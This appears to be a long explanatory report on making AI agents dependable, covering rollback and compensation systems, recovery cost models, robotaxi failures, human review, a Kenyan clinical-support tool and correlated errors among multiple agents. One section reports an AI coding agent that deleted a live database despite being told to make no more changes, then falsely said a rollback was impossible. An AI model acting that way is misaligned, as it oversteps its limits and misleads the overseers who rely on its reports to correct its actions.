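A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. If an agent damages a set of files, its operator can restore the copy and lose only the work done since. Checkpoints work well for anything on the operator's own machines, but they can't undo changes on another organization's systems. An airline, for example, can't restore a bank's records to an earlier state.

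A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A payment system might use one to mark a claim as paid and take the money out of the airline's account, so that a crash cannot leave one step done without the other. Transactions become impractical when the work takes hours or involves several companies, because other users may have to wait until it finishes.

For longer work, developers use sagas, which divide a job into short transactions and pair each with a compensating action that reverses its effects. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel, then the flight. This does not quite restore the original state, since the airline may charge a cancellation fee and someone else may have taken the last cheap seat.

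A safe stop, such as a driverless car pulling over, puts the system into a state in which it should do no further harm, but it doesn't undo what the system has already done.

Trying again after a fault can make matters worse. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank replies, so the agent doesn't know whether the bank has paid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a blind retry can duplicate the action, so the agent should first find out what happened to the original request. Attaching a unique number to each payment also helps, because the bank can then ignore a second copy.

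### AI agents that undo their own actions

Few AI agents can do much to recover from faults. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back, and even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps agents recover from failed actions. RAC sits between an agent and its tools and logs every action. When an action fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse and runs the compensating action for each completed step. It then reports to the agent what it has undone.

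The team tested RAC on τ²-bench, a successor to one of the customer service benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used. The same kind of agent succeeded on airline tasks 97% of the time with RAC and 82% without it, and on telecom tasks 99% of the time with RAC and 45% without it. But the benchmark can count a run as a success if the agent declines the task and leaves no side effects. The team recorded that RAC fully completed 81% of the airline tasks, and there is no matching figure for the agent without it. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensating actions in advance, also scored 97%.

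In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, with the third booking set up to fail, and then cancel the first two. It did so in two of three runs with RAC and in none without it. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three runs, which the researchers attribute to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to compare models, but the result suggests that RAC still depended on the model's judgement. By default, it relied on the model to identify which tool reverses which action, although developers can supply the pairs themselves.

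*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines checkpoints with compensating actions. The system saves the files and running programs on the agent's machine. For a remote database, it copies the original rows before the agent changes or deletes them and notes which rows the agent adds. To roll back, it restores the old rows and deletes the new ones. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so it can try something else.

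Planarian added about 3% to the time taken by 50 database tasks, including the time to save the state after each request and roll everything back. Recovery can therefore add little time, but the test did not depend on the agent finding a mistake, so it does not show that the agent would notice when it needed to recover. The ability to undo can also improve performance. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier positions scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that could not. An airline's agent could try out a difficult rebooking in a copy of the booking system, rather than experiment on passengers.

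The two systems treat irreversible actions in opposite ways. If RAC can't find a compensating action, it assumes the original action had no side effects. That is reasonable for printing a line of text but wrong for sending a letter that refuses a claim. Planarian blocks any remote request it can't undo, which is safer but would stop the refund agent from sending letters. Planarian's current version also supports only database commands and assumes nobody else is changing the same data.

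*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes a middle course between prevention and recovery. It classifies actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requires explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. *POLAR* (2026) goes further by working out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving the action.

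Rollback is harder when it would also undo other people's work. Suppose the refund agent wrongly cancels a passenger's seat and the rebooking agent gives it to someone else. Restoring the booking system to its earlier state would return the seat to the first passenger but take it from the second. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes tagging every change with the task that caused it, so that a system can reverse one agent's changes without undoing another's. The tags would reveal the conflict over the seat, but somebody would still have to decide who gets it.

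### What recovery is worth

Recovery can change which agent the airline should buy. With a loss of $100 per failure, the basic cost model gives an expected cost of $11 per claim for the $1 agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and $6 for the $5 agent that succeeds 99% of the time. Now suppose the airline can catch a share *r* of the failures and undo each of them for *u* dollars. The expected cost per claim becomes:

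*c* + (1 − *p*)(*ru* + (1 − *r*)*L*)

If the airline catches 90% of the cheap agent's failures and undoes each for $2, the average cost per claim is $1 + 0.1 × (0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $100), or $2.18. The cheap agent with recovery leaves one claim in a hundred wrong, the same as the expensive agent without it, and costs $3.82 less per claim. It would still cost less if recovery caught only 52% of its failures.

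Adding recovery to the expensive agent as well would lower its cost only to $5.12, because it has fewer failures to undo. With recovery on both agents, the expensive one becomes the better choice when a failure costs more than about $426, up from $44 without recovery.

The result depends heavily on which failures the airline catches. Suppose nine failures in ten cost $10 each and the tenth costs $910, so the average is still $100. If the airline catches only the $10 failures, it avoids at most 9% of the total cost.

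| Agent | No recovery | Catches 90% of failures at random | Catches only the small 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per claim, 90% success | $11.00 | $2.18 | $10.28 |
| $5 per claim, 99% success | $6.00 | $5.12 | $5.93 |

The last column may be the most realistic, because a misspelt name is easy to find and correct, while a fraudster who receives a large payment will move the money before anyone looks. An airline could therefore truthfully report that it reverses 90% of its errors and still bear most of the losses they cause.

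False alarms cost money too. If the airline also reverses 5% of the correct decisions, and each of those mistakes costs $20 to fix, recovery costs another 90 cents per claim.

Delaying an action can make an expensive failure recoverable. If the airline holds each large payment for a day and checks it overnight, it can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves. Passengers wait a day longer, but there are fewer lasting mistakes, so recovery competes with efficiency in this case.

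### When the recovery itself does harm

Waiting does not help someone a car has already injured. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car had tried to move out of traffic instead of staying put. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash.

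Pulling over is a standard safe stop and the right response to most minor crashes. It was dangerous here because the car's assessment of what had happened was wrong. A recovery action relies on the system's assessment of the situation, which is most likely to be wrong when recovery is needed.

Staying still can also cause trouble. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described Waymo's cars stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog delayed some responses, according to a company statement quoted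 by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and cars send 12. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 12 minutes. On a day with nine requests a minute, the same staff would have no queue. Armando Fox's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* makes the related point that no system can reach 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, if people have to take part in every operational decision.

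Stanford CIS also noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. A stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe when a hundred cars stop at once, and testing one car would not reveal the problem.

The rest of Waymo's response was standard. It told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). It then updated the fleet's software so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. These measures did not prevent later stoppages, which had different causes. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). That November, Waymo paused its service in the city after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026,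 *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones again after a software recall. The company had paused freeway rides in several cities after its cars entered active construction zones on May 18, 2026. It updated the software in the recall, and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return. In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

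California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents had happened despite the earlier corrections (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It also restricted freeway driving in its other cities.

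Waymo has a low rate of injury crashes on city streets, but these incidents show that a company can respond promptly to a failure, announce a repair and still not have fixed the problem. The ban was a kind of safe stop, since it kept the cars out of the conditions in which they had failed and left the rest of the service running.

### A rollback that the agent said was impossible

Recovery can work even when the system reports that it can't. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software company. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and got the data back.

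If Lemkin had believed the agent, a failure that took one command to reverse would have become permanent. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor guide to repairing it. The operator needs a list of checkpoints that the agent can't edit or misreport, and a way to restore them without the agent's help.

Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate the databases that developers experiment on from the ones their customers use. This is a preventive measure, and probably the right one. The rollback restored the data, but it could not have undone a message if the agent had sent one to every executive on the list.

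### Whether trust returns

A company that recovers from a failure may still lose the customer, since only a minority in Gartner's survey would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Experiments with robots suggest that what the system says after a failure, and when it says it, makes some difference.

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested in 2015 whether a robot could regain trust after a mistake, using a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. The robot guided people badly, then later offered to guide them again in an emergency. An apology or a promise to do better could restore trust if the robot gave it when asking people to follow again, but not immediately after the mistake. An airline might take this as a reason to explain what it has fixed when a passenger next opens a claim, as well as in its letter about the previous claim.

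Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In 2023, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reported an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to improve. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after repeated mistakes, and denial worked worst.

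In both experiments, the robot only spoke and never fixed the damage, so the results can't show whether a passenger who got the correct refund within an hour would use the agent again. The experiments also measured whether people regained trust, but not whether that trust was justified. If the refund agent apologises but keeps its outdated rule, a passenger who trusts it again is making a mistake. California's regulator has set a better condition for Waymo's return to the freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

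## Does human involvement make autonomous systems more dependable?

The usual way to catch an autonomous system's mistakes is to have a person check its work. The airline has a clerk approve large refunds, and Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation from staff before crossing a dark junction. These checks can also introduce errors, because a clerk who can correct wrong decisions can also overturn right ones.

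Suppose the refund agent gets a share *p* of claims right. The clerk corrects a share *a* of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *b* of its correct decisions. The final accuracy is:

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose a clerk reviewing an agent's decisions on claims corrects 60% of its mistakes but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the agent gets 90% of claims right, the clerk raises accuracy to 94.2%. If the agent gets 99% right, the same clerk lowers accuracy to 97.6%, because the agent makes so few mistakes that the clerk introduces more errors than they correct. To improve accuracy at that level, the clerk would have to overturn fewer than about 6 in 1,000 correct decisions.

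### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did alone and together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

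| Combination compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, on decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. Combining them showed a gain on open-ended creation tasks, such as writing a letter, but that result rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference in results between creation tasks and decision tasks, which had a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a claim, probably isn't due to chance.

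The relative ability of the people and the AI mattered most. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the combination did worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which means a high *a* and a low *b* in the formula.

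Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, and leaving out the outliers shrinks the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some of the numbers may be wrong, but finding the same pattern in a largely new set of papers supports the earlier finding.

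In the new data, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they had made no clear difference in 2024. These methods may not have caused the improvements, because the experiments that used them may have differed in other ways.

A reviewer may make a system more dependable even if the average score is low. A clerk who slightly lowers the refund agent's accuracy could still be worth employing if they stopped one $2 million fraud. The comparison with the better of the two also relies on hindsight, since the airline may not know in advance whether its clerks or its agent will do better on a new kind of claim.

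### Accepting work because the process looks reasonable

Over-reliance means that a person accepts output they should have rejected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows users a record of its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

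In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising work the agent had finished. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The comparison is rough because each format came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price from a page.

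For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and highlighted the relevant parts of each screenshot. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, but that difference is too small to mean much with 12 people. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

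The design of the checklist may explain some of that confidence. It put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. The airline's clerks would have the same problem if they checked refunds against the agent's summary. They need to see the booking and the current fare rules for themselves.

### Losing the thread, and when to check

A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to step in. Someone supervising an AI agent can lose track of a task in minutes, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills over years of monitoring. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study said it was hard to go back "if I don't check it immediately". In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues found that people waiting for an agent turned to other tasks and stopped supervising it.

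Most commercial agents ask for confirmation only when they finish, if at all. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people deal with the resulting mistakes and repeatedly saw the same four stages. The user sees that the result is wrong, inspects each step from the start until they find the first error, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from that step onwards.

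Frequent checks take time, while infrequent ones mean more inspection and rework after an error. To balance the two, the researchers built a model that finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time for the rest of the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirmation time + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × [time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to explain the correction + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

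*V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all *j*, which is the time remaining if the user checks at the best moments from then on. The program works backwards from the end of the task.

A simplified example shows the balance between time spent confirming results and time spent correcting errors. An agent rebooks a passenger in 12 steps, and a clerk checks the result every *k* steps. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take 10 seconds. The example leaves out the time to explain a correction and assumes that redone steps always come out right. An error then takes 10(*k* + 1) seconds to correct wherever it occurs, because an early error needs less inspection but more rework. With 90% accuracy per step, confirming and correcting each group of *k* steps takes an average of 10 + (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × 10(*k* + 1) seconds.

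| Clerk checks after every | Added time, steps 90% accurate | Added time, steps 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 144 seconds | 122 seconds |
| 2 steps | 94 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 4 steps | 82 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 6 steps | 86 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 12 steps (only at the end) | 103 seconds | 25 seconds |

The best of these schedules for the less accurate agent is a check every four steps, while a single check at the end is enough for the more accurate one.

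Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at the times the model chose, rather than once at the end, cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and only 2% when the mistake came midway, and they added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in this comparison contained a mistake, so the checks would save less time with an agent that often completes tasks without mistakes.

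In the model, a check always reveals any error. But people in the third Magentic-UI study caught barely half, and an overlooked error can be worse than an unchecked step. If a clerk approves step 4 by mistake and finds a problem at step 8, they will start looking at step 5 and miss the cause. The model also counts only time, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a compulsory check, like the airline's $500 approval rule, before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

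### When a more accurate update harms the team

As Gal and Grosz noted, an update can undo what users have learned about a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting its advice.

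The researchers tested the idea with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. An AI adviser was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also ignore the adviser and have the game work out the answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so players made money only by learning when the adviser was wrong, for example on blue squares.

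Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it introduced some, they did worse than players whose adviser had stayed at 80%.

A player who has learned the old pattern perfectly earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new errors, on 15% of objects, all fall where the player trusts the adviser. If the player keeps following the old rule, they now earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. The adviser is now more accurate, but the player loses nearly all their earnings until they learn the new pattern.

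Bansal and colleagues measure an updated model's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained one model that predicts hospital deaths, with 5,000 training examples instead of 200, its predictions improved, but its compatibility score was only 40%. Developers can raise the score by penalising new errors during training. In their tests, this reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but more as they pushed compatibility higher.

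Updates to language models can also introduce errors on questions that older versions answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older version correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, older versions solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for signs, such as low confidence, that would predict these errors, but none worked for every task and update.

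*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large drops in performance after a model update were almost twice as common for requirements missing from the model's instructions as for those stated in them. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 14% less likely to mention customer support information. A clerk who relied on the refund agent's letters to include a telephone number might not notice that it had gone. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that minor updates can be more stable than major ones, but not with every way of instructing the model. These studies tested models without their users, so they don't measure how much trouble the changes cause a team.

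### Penda Health's clinics

In Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, a clinician makes the decisions and a language model checks them, a reversal of the usual roles. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, reads their notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice they may ignore, and a red pop-up that they must acknowledge, although they can still keep their decision.

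*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The error rates in the table are for the main study period and are derived from the reductions the paper reports.

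| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% | 13% |

Showing clinicians red alerts made little difference in the first month. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda's managers found the alerts generally sound, so they watched how people worked. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

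Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Colleagues who used the tool well helped the others, and managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it, although the language model had not changed. Penda had decided against slower reasoning models because good advice would be useless if it came too late, so efficiency here was part of fitting in with human work.

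Better fit is the most likely reason for the improvement, but Penda made several changes at once, and clinicians were also getting used to the tool. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in testing errors did not grow. The doctors rated written notes rather than the care itself, and often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyse it.

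A randomized trial that began days later tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Because treatment failed for so few patients in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

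This time nobody introduced extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. This is under-reliance, the opposite of what happened with Magentic-UI. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. An airline that worries only about clerks approving everything could therefore overlook clerks who ignore good warnings.

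Agweyu and colleagues warn that long use of such tools could erode clinicians' skills. The earlier study offers some evidence against this. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but not among the others. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned from the corrections, perhaps because they still had to reach a decision before the software commented on it. Korom and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last if Penda took the tool away.

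### When a person's involvement helps

A person adds most when they know something the system doesn't. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the software AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed, and she thinks she would have missed it on any other day. The software could not listen to the child's heart. A refund clerk who sees only the agent's data can add much less than one who can telephone the passenger.

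The person must also be able to see the error. A clerk can compare a refund with the price on the ticket, but cannot easily tell that the agent overlooked a second booking. Similarly, participants in the Magentic-UI studies could check individual facts, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

Finally, the person needs the time and authority to act. Penda first considered running its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A clerk who has to review 200 refunds an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will approve nearly all of them if refusing one requires a manager's permission. If the airline can't afford more clerks, it should have them review fewer claims, giving priority to those that involve large sums or facts the agent can't check, and let them stop a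 payment themselves.

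## What changes when several agents act together?

An airline that can't afford more clerks might have a second agent check the refund agent's work, or split each claim among specialized agents. Suppose one agent reads the passenger's message, another finds the fare rule and a third sends the payment. Errors add up as they do over the steps of a long task. If each agent is right 95% of the time and none catches another's mistakes, about 86% of claims come out right.

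A group can also fail when every member follows its instructions. The refund agent may repay a passenger for a cancelled flight while the rebooking agent gives the same passenger a free seat on the next one. If the airline then tells each agent to act only after the other has finished, both may wait forever, like the four cars that Sifakis and Harel imagined at a junction. In an example from Pan, Hong and Xie, software retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part appears to have failed when examined alone.

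### What a second and third opinion are worth

One reason to use several agents is redundancy, since the others can outvote an agent that makes a mistake. Suppose three agents each decide whether to approve a claim, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote gets only 2.8% of claims wrong, but this assumes that the agents err independently. They don't if all three read the same outdated fare rule. Suppose half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, which affects 5% of claims and makes all three agents wrong together. On the other 95% of claims, each agent errs with probability *q* = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The vote is then wrong with probability:

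0.05 + 0.95 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) = 0.058

| Agents voting | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With the shared cause, adding agents cannot bring the error rate below 5%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which uses a similar model, adds that whatever combines the votes can also fail, and extra agents don't reduce that risk. It mentions sending a case to a person when the agents disagree. If the errors were independent and the clerk were always right, sending those cases to the clerk would cut the airline's error rate from 2.8% to 0.1%. With the shared cause, the rate would fall only from 5.8% to 5.0%, because three agents that apply the same wrong rule agree with each other.

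### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the study controlled for company. An airline that replaces three weak agents with three strong ones should see fewer errors, but the agents may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

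Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

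A formula in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If *N* agents have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth about:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

In the airline's example with the shared cause, *ρ* is 0.47, so three agents are worth about one and a half.

Voting can still help if the agents work from different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways, with different inputs, to classify speakers at council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the vote was more accurate than any single method. Using a different model also helped in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), where it made agents less likely to fail together in all six comparisons. Switching vendors as well brought no consistent further benefit, though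 the experiment tried only one model from each kind of vendor. For the refund agent, a checker that reads the fare rules from the airline's current policy would probably help more than a different model that reads the old copy.

### Failures between agents

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of such groups into 14 types. They based the list on a close reading of 150 records of agents at work, according to the conference version of the paper. The types fall into three categories:

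- system design, as when an agent does not keep to its role;
- misalignment between agents, as when one ignores what another has told it;
- verification, as when a checker approves a wrong result.

The systems first studied ran on models that are now outdated, so how often each problem occurred in them is a poor guide to current agents, but the same problems persist. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the original list of problems to agents that can consult a stronger model, and found that the most common errors were ignoring the other agent's input and checking results incorrectly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of forecasting agents in which criticism from the majority suppressed a correct minority view. In another group, the later agents settled on a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found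 any real evidence.

Each handoff between agents adds some risk. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) used 1,642 records to estimate how often one agent's instructions to another go astray. Its figures imply a rate of 2.3% to 5.6% per handoff, depending on what counts as a failure. If handoffs fail independently, a job with ten of them has a 21% to 44% chance of at least one failure.

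### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message each other directly. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

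| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% |

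Financial analysis suited teams because its parts are separate. One agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings or looked at operations. In crafting, by contrast, each step depends on earlier ones. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and spent much of its budget on messages.

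Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the office tasks in the table are an exception. The effect behind it was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks.

The program that combined the independent teams' answers neither compared them nor took a vote, so those teams' poor results aren't evidence against voting. The paper also reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. By the paper's other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

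### When no agent owns the result

A team can neglect a goal that any of its members would have pursued alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders that ran on the same model.

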